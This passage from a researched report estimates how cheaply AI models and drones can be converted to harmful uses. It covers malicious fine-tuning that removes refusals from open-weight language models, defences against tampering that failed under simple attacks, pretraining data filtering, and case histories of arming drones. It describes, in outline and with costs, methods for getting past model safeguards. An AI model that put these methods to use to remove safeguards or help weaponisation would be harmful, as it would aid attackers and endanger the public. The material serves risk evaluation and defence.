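The scores also look more alarming than they should, because a model that guessed at random among four answers would be right a quarter of the time. A model that knew no biology but complied with 95 per cent of requests would therefore score 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also do worse on the dangerous questions than on the harmless ones that stand in for them. They did not check whether the dangerous answers were correct, and publishing a set of correct answers would itself have been hazardous.

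Making a model willing to help with harm can also make it less capable. After fine-tuning, the models' scores on ordinary trivia questions fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with the smallest losses in the largest models. A cheaper method, which alters the weights without any training, left the quality of the answers about the same. An evaluator who tried only fine-tuning would have underestimated how capable a model an attacker could get.

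### The price of ability

Testing ability takes more effort because the evaluator has to try to teach the model something. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight language model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) applied what they called malicious fine-tuning to the larger of the model's two versions, in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget of around seven figures in dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The budget is part of that assumption, not a measurement of what the conversion cost.

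The team first used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, to make the model comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model stayed about as good at general science questions. The team kept this version for comparison, to separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of further training.

For biology, the team then trained the model to use a web browser while answering questions. They used public and internal question sets, with extra material on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where the model was furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test and blocked websites that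 contained solutions.

The main baseline was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from other companies, but only in biology.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
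|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
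| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks | Both 0 per cent without hints | Not compared |

Results on the long-answer questions show that testing only the released model can miss much of what a converted model can do. The released gpt-oss scored about zero because it always refused. Human experts scored roughly 20 per cent, and the converted model scored higher. Despite the extra training, the converted model still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

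Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a browser. So even in a test designed to raise ability, much of the gain came from willingness to answer and from a tool that an attacker could add fairly easily. Neither change helped in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, and the fine-tuned one didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of cases. Its scores on the professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. It tended to fail for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up and guessing, and more practice at hacking did little to fix these problems.

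An attacker could also keep trying. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional puzzles. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws might accept that, but someone breaking into a live system would probably be noticed long before then.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could already do in biology but would not advance the frontier, and the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. If anything, the comparison with other open-weight models overstated the risk gpt-oss added, because the team had not fine-tuned the others.

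In the notation used for the search drone, OpenAI estimated latent capacity, L(S, H, b), for one very large budget b. Testing only a large budget is efficient when the result is low, because an attacker with less money should do no better. But if the fine-tuned model had been dangerous, the test would not have shown whether the attacker needed a million dollars or a thousand. To find the repurposing cost, C(S, H, q), the team would have had to repeat the work with smaller budgets until the model fell below the standard.

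The reassurance also depends on OpenAI's engineers having done at least as well as a determined attacker would. They had unusually good training software, but they list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were basic. They also did not try adding back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which an attacker might do.

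### Tests of 2026 releases

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes analysis under malicious fine-tuning as necessary for judging the worst case but "currently uncommon in practice". It adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate that worst case rigorously. Tse and colleagues, in a framework from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, also call such tests necessary before an open-weight release.

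The closest 2026 counterpart to the gpt-oss tests comes from the American company Thinking Machines, which released the open-weight model Inkling in July. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company found no help for attackers beyond what existing open-weight models offered. It calls the exercise a search for worst-case capabilities, but the training it describes was aimed only at compliance. The study therefore shows what Inkling can do when it complies, but gives much less evidence about what an attacker could train it to do. The company gives its conclusion without the scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the result was.

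Inkling is also expensive to run. It has 975 billion parameters, and Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) specifies 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips for the full version, or eight for a compressed one. An attacker would have to rent or buy these chips even if someone else had already removed the refusals. A count of training examples doesn't include this cost.

Meta decided against malicious fine-tuning when evaluating a smaller open-weight model that writes computer code. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that the evaluation assumes a malicious user who is not an expert in developing language models. Meta plans to include such fine-tuning in future evaluations. Assuming a non-expert is reasonable for most users, but it overlooks that attackers can help one another. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish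 the result. An ordinary user can then download and run it, so Meta's non-expert might never have to fine-tune anything.

Meta's results also show that it can be hard to tell willingness from ability without converting the model. The company gave 40 hacking puzzles to its own model and to other open-weight models, including gpt-oss. Meta's model solved ten and gpt-oss solved eleven, but none of the hard ones. Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes described a strategy in general terms without carrying it out, and suggested that these might be "soft refusals". OpenAI's team had found that the same model never refused in its own hacking tests. The tests may have differed, or one team may have counted as a refusal what the other counted as a failure. Running the puzzles on a version of gpt-oss trained to comply would have helped to show whether the model was unwilling or unable to solve them.

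AI models have become much better at hacking since OpenAI tested gpt-oss. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working attacks without human guidance. The models OpenAI tested in 2025 scored zero on simulated networks, but an evaluator should not assume that a newer model would also fail.

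### A test for the search drone

Evaluators who succeed in converting a benign system have built the harmful system they were worried about. OpenAI dealt with this by keeping the fine-tuned weights private and describing the training only in outline. Urbina's team withheld details of its method, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more. Even so, Ekins later asked of the work, "should it have even happened?"

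The drone company could avoid much of this difficulty by converting its detector to a harmless stand-in task, such as finding deer. Deer are convenient because they are warm, they are found on the same hillsides as lost hikers, and the detector has not learned to mark them. The suggested protocol below borrows its search procedure from Henderson and colleagues and follows the gpt-oss tests in separating willingness from ability.

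1. Set the standard. The converted detector must find 80 per cent of the deer in night-time thermal images, with no more than one false alarm in every ten images.
2. Choose the attacker. A hobbyist already owns the drone and a gaming computer, can program a little, and has $300 and two weekends.
3. Check for locks. The hobbyist tries to load a slightly altered detector onto the drone. This measures the nearest thing the drone has to willingness.
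4. Collect data. The hobbyist films deer and labels the images. The evaluator films other hillsides for the final test and keeps those images back.
5. Train on 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 images, with up to 50 trials for each amount, and repeat the search on several random samples of the images.
6. Repeat the training from random weights, and again from a general-purpose detector that anyone can download.
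7. Record every unit of cost, including failed runs, then fly the drone with the best detector to see whether it still works in the air.

These results are invented to show how an evaluator would read such a test. Each figure is the percentage of deer that a detector finds while staying within the limit on false alarms.

| Labelled images | Search drone's detector | General detector | Random weights |
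|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 52 | 41 | 6 |
| 100 | 74 | 68 | 15 |
| 300 | 83 | 81 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 88 | 88 | 61 |

With 100 images, the hobbyist can find 74 per cent of the deer using the company's detector. That is far more than the 15 per cent with random weights, but only six points more than with the general detector. Both trained detectors pass the standard somewhere between 100 and 300 images, and the random one doesn't pass it at all.

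The hobbyist's time would probably cost more than the computing. Filming might take three evenings of three hours each, and labelling 300 images at a minute each takes five hours. Those fourteen hours fit into two weekends. If a training trial lasts 12 minutes, 50 trials take ten hours, but the computer can run them overnight for the price of the electricity. A professional who already had labelled images could skip most of the filming and labelling.

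Testing five hobbyists would give a better estimate of the effort required than testing one, because somebody else might have noticed a mistake in the labels on the first evening. The company could also repeat the test with sheep, tents and parked cars. If each took roughly 200 images, the company could be fairly confident that another easily visible object would take a similar number. If tents took 30 and cars took 3,000, the deer result would be a poor guide to how many images other objects would need.

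The test can show how quickly the detector learns something new from thermal images, and whether an amateur can get the altered software running on the drone. But it covers only one of the ways to repurpose the drone. The number of images needed to train the detector on deer would greatly overstate the difficulty of following people, which takes no retraining. The test also doesn't measure how hard it is to fit a payload or connect a detection to a physical action.

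Deer also don't try to hide from a thermal camera, so tests on deer could greatly underestimate how much training the detector would need to find people who do. The company could study this harmlessly by paying volunteers to hide on a hillside. But training the detector until it found them would make it better at finding people who don't want to be found, and the company would then have to decide what to do with it.

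## Whether a measured cost holds for other attackers and over time

Suppose the drone company finds a way to make its detector resist retraining. It repeats the deer test with five hobbyists, and none of them reaches the standard for $300. This doesn't prove that the conversion costs more than $300, because a sixth hobbyist might manage it for less. A success by any one of the five would have shown that $300 is enough.

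### What a failed attempt proves

A successful conversion sets an upper bound on C(S, H, q), but a claim that a system is safe to publish requires a lower bound. To prove that the cost exceeds some budget b, an evaluator would have to show that every method within b falls short, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

Adding a few testers does little to rule out that many hobbyists could do the conversion. If a share p of all hobbyists could do it, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all fail is (1 − p)^n. With five testers and a p of 45 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent, so five failures are just about compatible with nearly half of all hobbyists being able to do it. Ruling out a share of 5 per cent at the same level of confidence takes 59 failures with no successes. Even then, if a thousand people tried, nearly 50 might succeed, and any one of them could publish the altered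 weights for everybody else. The calculation also assumes that the testers resemble the attackers, but a stalker may keep trying after the second weekend, when a paid volunteer stops.

We know of no limit on what a published set of weights can learn that is as firm as the physical limit on the search drone's payload. People who evaluate software therefore have to rely on weaker evidence, which is that attacks have failed.

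### Defences that failed a second test

Tamper resistance is how much further training a model's safeguards withstand before they fail. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues described a method that removes knowledge about weapons from a language model, then trains the model against simulated attacks so that the knowledge is hard to restore. They called it the first method to hold up under the 28 rigorous attacks they considered, and claimed it resisted up to 5,000 training steps.

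Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this defence and an earlier one called RepNoise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code, data and settings, but randomised the order of the training examples. They needed to try only a few orders before the defence failed. The original code had fixed the order, so repeating the original test would not have revealed this weakness. The newer defence also failed when they varied the randomness. Other small changes, such as a different version of the training software or a slightly different format for the test questions, could also change the results a great deal.

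These were small models by current standards, and Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still raise costs for some attackers. A more lasting problem is that most of the 28 attacks were variations on fine-tuning with different settings, chosen by the team that had built the defence. The formula above assumes independent testers, and 28 attacks that all miss the same weakness may provide little more evidence than one. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that developers who test a defence only against fine-tuning can miss cheaper ways around it.

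Qi and colleagues recommend claiming less. They point to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover a burglar with more time. The drone company could similarly claim that five hobbyists, each with $300 and two weekends, failed to reach the standard by fine-tuning in tests that ended on 1 December 2026. That claim is true, but much narrower than "the detector is hard to convert".

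### Deep Ignorance

A developer can also try to stop a model from learning the harmful material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this for biology related to biological weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed in what the team had filtered out of the training text.

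The filter used a list of key terms that the team drew from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. The stricter version removed any document that contained two or more of the terms, which was about 8 per cent of documents in the main phase of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final phase. A milder version sent the suspect documents in the final phase to a small AI classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

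To test what the models knew, the team used a public set of multiple-choice biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. For about a third of them, three other language models all picked the right answer without seeing the question, so the team dropped those items. It also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. Guessing scores 25 per cent on either version.

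| Score, per cent | No filter | Stricter filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, answers side by side | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biology, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge across many subjects | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The stricter filter lowered general ability scores by about half a point on average, and the milder one had no detectable effect on these tests. But the unfiltered model didn't know much biology, so filtering could prevent only a modest amount of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

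The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens of relevant text. The models substantially resisted this training throughout, whereas earlier defences, added after the main training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. However, filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information in documents it was given, and none of the defences the team tried withstood retraining combined with such documents. The team notes that its attacks give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, since other attackers might be more effective.

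Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of this size costs about $50, assuming ten hours on an H200 chip at $5 an hour. They treat such a run as enough to undo the filter, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted it. The disagreement hardly matters for most decisions, because a run ten times as long would still cost only about $500. O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. Anyone with the equipment, code and skill for 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost.

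### Whether good data is the bottleneck

O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part may be finding suitable training data. The documents and questions in their experiment came from a benchmark project covering biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, whose makers reported spending over $200,000. From this they suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to collect such data, and perhaps more if the material were truly dangerous. On these figures, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing.

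The argument is plausible, but like any measured cost, the $200,000 is only what one careful group spent, in this case on data and test questions in three fields. An attacker who needs only the data for one field may find a cheaper way to get it. Data is also mainly a cost of the first conversion, because later attackers pay nothing for it if the first one shares it.

Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which the data is already mostly public. They trained models on proteins, leaving out those of viruses, and then measured the cost of restoring the lost performance. The most expensive case, a model with 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on an H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. A model about a fifth of that size cost roughly $15. The cost rises with size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They measured how well the models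 predict properties of viral proteins, which is very different from measuring harm. But their attempts succeeded, so their figures are a firm upper limit on the cost of restoring that predictive ability.

Developers can make a model harder to retrain than filtering alone does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and also pushed the model away from such text at intervals throughout its original training. The resulting model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as a filtered one before it could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. But that fine-tuning took only 2.09 million tokens, and the computing costs about four cents, compared with about a fifth of a cent for the model that was only filtered. These costs are based on the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations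 per parameter per token, and on the chip speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assume.

The advantage over filtering grew with model size, so four cents is a poor guide to the cost of attacking a large model. Filtering also failed after about 100,000 tokens here but held up against 305 million in Deep Ignorance. Much of the difference probably comes from the standard of performance, since learning to predict the next word of a medical paper is easier than learning the facts an expert would know.

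### What evaluators still cannot establish

Casper and O'Brien, who led Deep Ignorance, also led a review of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers test defences added after the main training, the best resistance they find is several hundred steps. Attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes and tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether anybody can build enough resistance into a model to meaningfully hinder attackers, or how far the need for training data holds them back.

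Evaluators also have trouble choosing which attacks to test. An attacker can vary the data, the length of training and many other settings, or alter the weights without any training. Testing every combination would be impractical, and nobody knows which ones evaluators can safely skip. No existing set of tests comes close to covering the full range.

Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but less well for narrow topics. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on gpt-oss as a case where it did little. They don't know whether a model could work out dangerous facts from harmless text, or whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. In hacking, the knowledge needed for attack and defence overlaps so much that a filter might not be able to separate them.

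The review also looked at ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families from 2025 and found that only gpt-oss came with a published test of tampering. Some of the other developers may have run tests without reporting them.

### How soon a result expires

A successful conversion remains useful evidence over time, since what Maiwald and colleagues did for under $80 in October 2026 will probably cost no more in 2028. A failed attempt becomes weaker evidence that a system is hard to convert, because the published weights stay the same while the tools for altering them improve.

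Other AI models are among those tools. A hobbyist who can't write training code can ask a language model to write it. The best closed models would probably help most, but their providers can turn away someone who wants to follow people at night. An evaluator might therefore assume that the hobbyist has to manage without them, but this holds only until somebody publishes an equally good model. Downloadable models can already do a lot. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of the research organisation's findings, lists an October 2026 test in which one of them turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at costs of around $1,000.

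The best downloadable models are now only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models, and the best American one was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of capabilities, but a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity alone (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. These estimates also date quickly. The review by Casper and colleagues appeared in 2026 and still gives a lag of 6 to 12 months.

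If the best closed model on the day of the test was released on 1 December 2026, then with a lag of 93 days an equally capable downloadable model would arrive around 4 March 2027. If the hobbyist's main obstacle is a software lock on the drone, the cybersecurity lag is the better guide, and the date moves to June. Both dates assume that the next lag will be about as long as the last one.

### A date for retesting

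Evaluators need to calculate the cost of computing separately. Suppose the company next releases a larger model that takes spoken instructions from rescuers and has been trained to resist conversion. The cheapest conversion the company's evaluators can find takes 300 hours on an H100, which costs $1,200 at $4 an hour. A hobbyist with $300 can buy only 75 hours.

Let g be the factor by which a dollar goes further each year, through cheaper computing and better methods together. Then

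cost after t years = cost today ÷ g^t

and the result expires when that cost has fallen to the attacker's budget b:

t = ln(cost today ÷ b) ÷ ln g

Suppose that in a year computing gets 20 per cent cheaper and better methods cut the amount needed by a factor of 2.4. Then g is 3. The hobbyist's $300 buys 75 hours of computing today, the equivalent of 225 of today's hours after one year, and 675 after two. It reaches the equivalent of 300 hours after ln 4 ÷ ln 3, or 1.26 years, which is early March 2028.

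That date is too late, because $1,200 is only what the evaluators' best attempt cost. A cleverer attacker may already be able to do it for less. The company can allow for this by dividing the measured cost by a safety margin m:

t = ln(cost today ÷ (m × b)) ÷ ln g

With a margin of 2, the time falls to 0.63 years, and the result expires on 19 July 2027. The table gives the time in months for other assumptions.

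| Yearly gain, g | No margin | Margin of 2 | Margin of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 41 | 21 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The company could estimate g by repeating the same conversion every year. If the $1,200 job costs $400 a year later, g was 3. The margin is harder to choose, and it matters more. With a margin of 4, the result expires immediately, however slowly computing improves. The gap between the thousands of steps that developers report and the several hundred that outsiders find suggests a margin of about 10. By the same formula, a company that wants to wait a year before retesting needs a measured cost of at least b × m × g, which here is $300 × 10 × 3, or $9,000. The $50 run against the Deep Ignorance models is far below that, unless the data really does cost tens of thousands of dollars.

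The formula suits computing better than data because the price of computing tends to fall gradually, while a training set can suddenly become free. With a margin of 2, a downloadable assistant may catch up by 4 March 2027, and $300 may buy enough computing by 19 July. The company should plan to retest by 4 March, or sooner if somebody publishes a suitable training set before then.

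## What it has taken to arm civilian drones and robots

A hobbyist who retrains the search drone's detector for $300 changes only what the drone recognises. Turning the drone into a weapon would also require a payload, a way to use it, someone trained to fly the mission and, in a long campaign, a supply of replacements. Armies and armed groups have done all this with real machines since 2000. Their costs give some idea of whether the autonomy or everything around it is the expensive part of a conversion.

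### The Predator, 2000 to 2001

The Predator is the best-documented case, although it was a military aircraft from the start. It was a slow, unarmed surveillance drone that American crews flew by remote control. Its maker, General Atomics, had given the wings attachment points, hoping they might one day carry weapons. The Predator's history therefore shows what it took to arm a military surveillance drone, which is only part of what it takes to arm a civilian one.

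*Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) follows the work on the Predator drone almost day by day. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the US Air Force wanted the Predator to mark targets for other aircraft with a laser. Engineers had a working version in just under three weeks, but the drone's front landing gear collapsed after the first test and damaged the laser. The replacement reached the war in time to guide one bomb, the day before Serbia accepted peace terms. The Air Force then removed the lasers and stored them because it had no official requirement for them.

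In June 2000, General John Jumper ordered an Air Force office for rapid projects to arm the drone with a missile that Army helicopters already carried. An early briefing estimated the cost at $485,000. Three weeks later, the office offered two plans: a hurried one that would take three months and cost $1.5 million, and a more careful one that would take nine months and cost $1.3 million. Jumper told the office to do both and promised $3 million.

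The engineers had to strengthen the Predator's wings, get its computer to work with the missile and find out whether a launch would make the drone crash. By 17 October they had done all they legally could. Government lawyers were still deciding whether an armed Predator counted as a cruise missile under a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union, and until they did, nobody could attach a missile to a complete aircraft. The engineers had got round this for a while by taking the wings off and testing them on sawhorses. They received permission on 22 December, when General Atomics had closed for the holidays.

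The Predator fired its first live missile in flight on 21 February 2001, 245 days after Jumper's order. Work had stopped for 10 of those days to wait for budget approval, 66 because of the treaty question and 11 for the holidays. These delays added up to 87 days, more than a third of the total.

The drone still wasn't a usable weapon. The missile was designed to destroy tanks, and in tests that spring it often did little harm to anyone inside a building. A consultant had to devise a communications link, which other experts insisted would never work, so that a crew in the United States could fly the drone over Afghanistan. Crews developed tactics all summer while officials argued about whether the CIA could legally use the drone. The first combat strike came on 7 October 2001, more than 15 months after the order. It destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, presumably bodyguards of the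 Taliban leader the crew had been following.

A human crew recognised and chose the targets, so this work did not include software for either task. The $3 million paid for only a small part of the final weapon. The Army already had more than 11,000 of the missiles in stock, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*, and the Air Force already had the drones, the pilots and the test ranges. Someone starting without these would have needed much more than $3 million.

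### Shop-bought drones in Iraq and Syria

The Islamic State began with small four-rotor drones that anyone could buy. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) describes how the group added a simple mechanism for dropping a small munition. According to one earlier study, a "sophisticated high schooler" could make such a mechanism. The pilot hovered the drone over a target and released the munition. The drones came with software that held them steady, so the group did not have to develop that autonomy itself.

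Everything else took an organisation. Rassler thinks careful planning started at least a year before the campaign escalated in late 2016. The group bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers made some of the purchases through firms they had set up in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. The territory the group had captured gave it factories, explosives and places to train. Its pilots had a four-page form listing checks to make before and after each flight.

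At the peak, in the spring of 2017, the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month. An American general recalled a day when about 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. Military officials believe the bombings killed little more than a dozen people in all. If the pace lasted from February to June, as Rassler thinks likely, the group carried out 300 to 500 attacks, or 25 to 40 for each death. Far more people were wounded. A surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital alone was receiving at least ten a day.

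How well the conversion worked therefore depends on how success is measured. Moreland (2025), in *Rogues with Robots*, writes that these drones had limited tactical use but greatly affected morale and kept air defences on constant alert.

By September 2017, reported sightings had fallen to seven for the month. Shops were still selling the drones, and the additions were as easy to make as before, but the group had lost Mosul, along with much of its territory and many of its people. This suggests that the workshops, supplies and crews had mattered more than the drones themselves. It isn't a clean test, because the group's enemies were also getting better at stopping drones.

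### Free flight software in Ukraine

Many of the drones used in the war in Ukraine run on software that hobbyists wrote. The typical one is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, an overwhelming majority of the drones on both sides rely on open-source software such as Betaflight, which turns the pilot's commands into stable flight. Righetti and Boulanin also report that Ukrainian makers of one-way attack drones use it widely.

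The Linux Foundation's *Drone & Flight Controller Firmware* values ten open-source projects of this kind at $889 million, including $622 million for one autopilot, PX4. No drone maker would need to rewrite all of that code, so the figure greatly overstates what any one of them saves, but it does indicate how much work others have already done for someone arming a civilian drone.

The programmers can do little about this. The developers of ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, promise in their code of conduct not to knowingly help anyone turn a system into a weapon. But the promise binds only the developers, and ITC.ua points out that it does not legally restrict users.

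The Australian Army Research Centre reports that seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and that more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, a 900-fold increase. Betaflight, the free flight-control software, was available in both years, so the growth must have come mainly from money, factories, parts and people. By 2025, companies were building most of these drones as weapons, from designs and components that originated in hobby drones, so they weren't conversions in the strict sense.

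### The attack of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used small drones to attack Russian bombers at air bases as far away as Siberia. The operation took over 18 months to plan, according to *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The SBU smuggled about 150 drones into Russia, hid them in trucks and launched 117 of them close to the bases, while the pilots stayed outside Russia. The drones flew on ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software. Chris Anderson, who started ArduPilot in his basement 18 years earlier, called the attack "crazy", according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*.

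The drones were cheap. RANE (2025), a risk-intelligence company, calculates that the 117 drones cost $600 to $1,000 each, or $70,000 to $117,000 in total, not counting logistics and the clandestine work. American University (2025) puts the cost of a drone with its battery and warhead at well under $3,000, which would bring the total to less than $351,000.

Nobody has published the cost of the other 18 months of work, but it could have exceeded the price of the drones. Even ten people paid $2,000 a month each would have cost $360,000 over that time. The operation also needed trucks, border crossings, reconnaissance and a way to get everyone out of Russia before the launch.

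Estimates of the damage differ by a factor of two or more.

| Source of the estimate | Aircraft hit | Of which destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SBU and President Zelensky | 41 | About half |
| US officials | Up to 20 | About 10 |
| Janes, from video and satellite images | 14 confirmed, 8 more possible | 12 |

The Ukrainian claims come from Meduza (2025) and the American ones from Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). The count in Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) deserves the most weight, because Janes, a defence-intelligence company, matched video of the strikes to aircraft visible in satellite images. By that count, Ukraine launched about ten drones for every aircraft it destroyed. Janes also reports that the strike on a fifth base failed when the munitions exploded on the way.

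It is unclear how autonomous the drones were. The SBU said some used AI to continue after losing their signal. CSIS found no public confirmation of autonomous strikes, and Federico Borsari of the Center for European Policy Analysis found no direct evidence of AI guidance. If the drones did use AI, it needn't have been advanced. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that AI in such drones often means simple algorithms trained on narrow data, in this case reportedly pictures of old Russian aircraft in Ukrainian museums.

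### Guidance for the last few hundred metres

The price of an add-on guidance module comes closest to measuring what autonomy costs. The pilot flies the drone towards a target and selects it, and the module then steers the rest of the way, even if jamming cuts the radio link. One widely used module comes from The Fourth Law, which Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded in 2023. He had previously co-founded Petcube, which makes cameras for watching pets.

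The guidance module costs about $100, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* reports that guidance adds 10 per cent to the price of a drone, and lists a night version with a thermal camera at 48,000 hryvnias. Guidance would then account for about 4,400 hryvnias of that price, or roughly $100, which matches UAS Vision's figure. A daytime drone from another maker cost 18,500 hryvnias (about $450) with the module included, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025). The thermal camera may therefore add more to the price than the guidance does.

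These prices are for copies of a module that has already been developed. ENISA's distinction between working out an attack and repeating it applies here too, because a company took about two years to bring the first module to mass production. Development also required data that a newcomer would not have. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine retrained publicly available AI models on its own extensive footage from the front.

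A March 2025 CSIS report, quoted in Breaking Defense, says that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to around 70 or 80 per cent. The report also calls this a three- or four-fold improvement, although going from 15 to 75 per cent would be fivefold. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, April 2026) reports that the makers claim a somewhat smaller improvement, of two to four times.

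In early trials all of the first ten launches hit, according to RBC-Ukraine, which cites Le Monde. A drone that hits only 74 per cent of the time would do the same in about one series of ten launches out of twenty, so the trials are compatible with the CSIS figure. They don't show how often the drone hits when the enemy is hiding and the pilot is tired.

Whatever the exact gain, a little arithmetic shows why armies want these modules:

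cost per hit = cost per flight ÷ share of flights that hit

Suppose a flight costs $1,000, of which $400 is the drone and the rest is the payload, the crew's time and transport. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, each hit costs about $6,670. Adding a $100 module that raises the hit rate to 75 per cent cuts that to about $1,470. Even if the module only doubles the rate to 30 per cent, the cost per hit falls to about $3,670. The saving is large because the $100 module makes a $1,000 flight more likely to hit, but the module doesn't help someone who can't get a payload or train a crew.

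Autonomy also does part of the crew's job. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that training for the new AI drones takes only 30 minutes. DroneXL (2026) reported in July that The Fourth Law and a drone manufacturer had certified a model, begun that spring, that flies about 40 km and completes its attack run without a pilot at the controls. By then, factories were fitting The Fourth Law's modules to tens of thousands of drones a month. That is a minority of Ukraine's output of 4.5 million drones a year, or 375,000 a month, but other companies also make guidance modules.

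CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found in 2025 that modules for steering to a chosen target do not typically find, select and engage targets on their own.

### Ground robots

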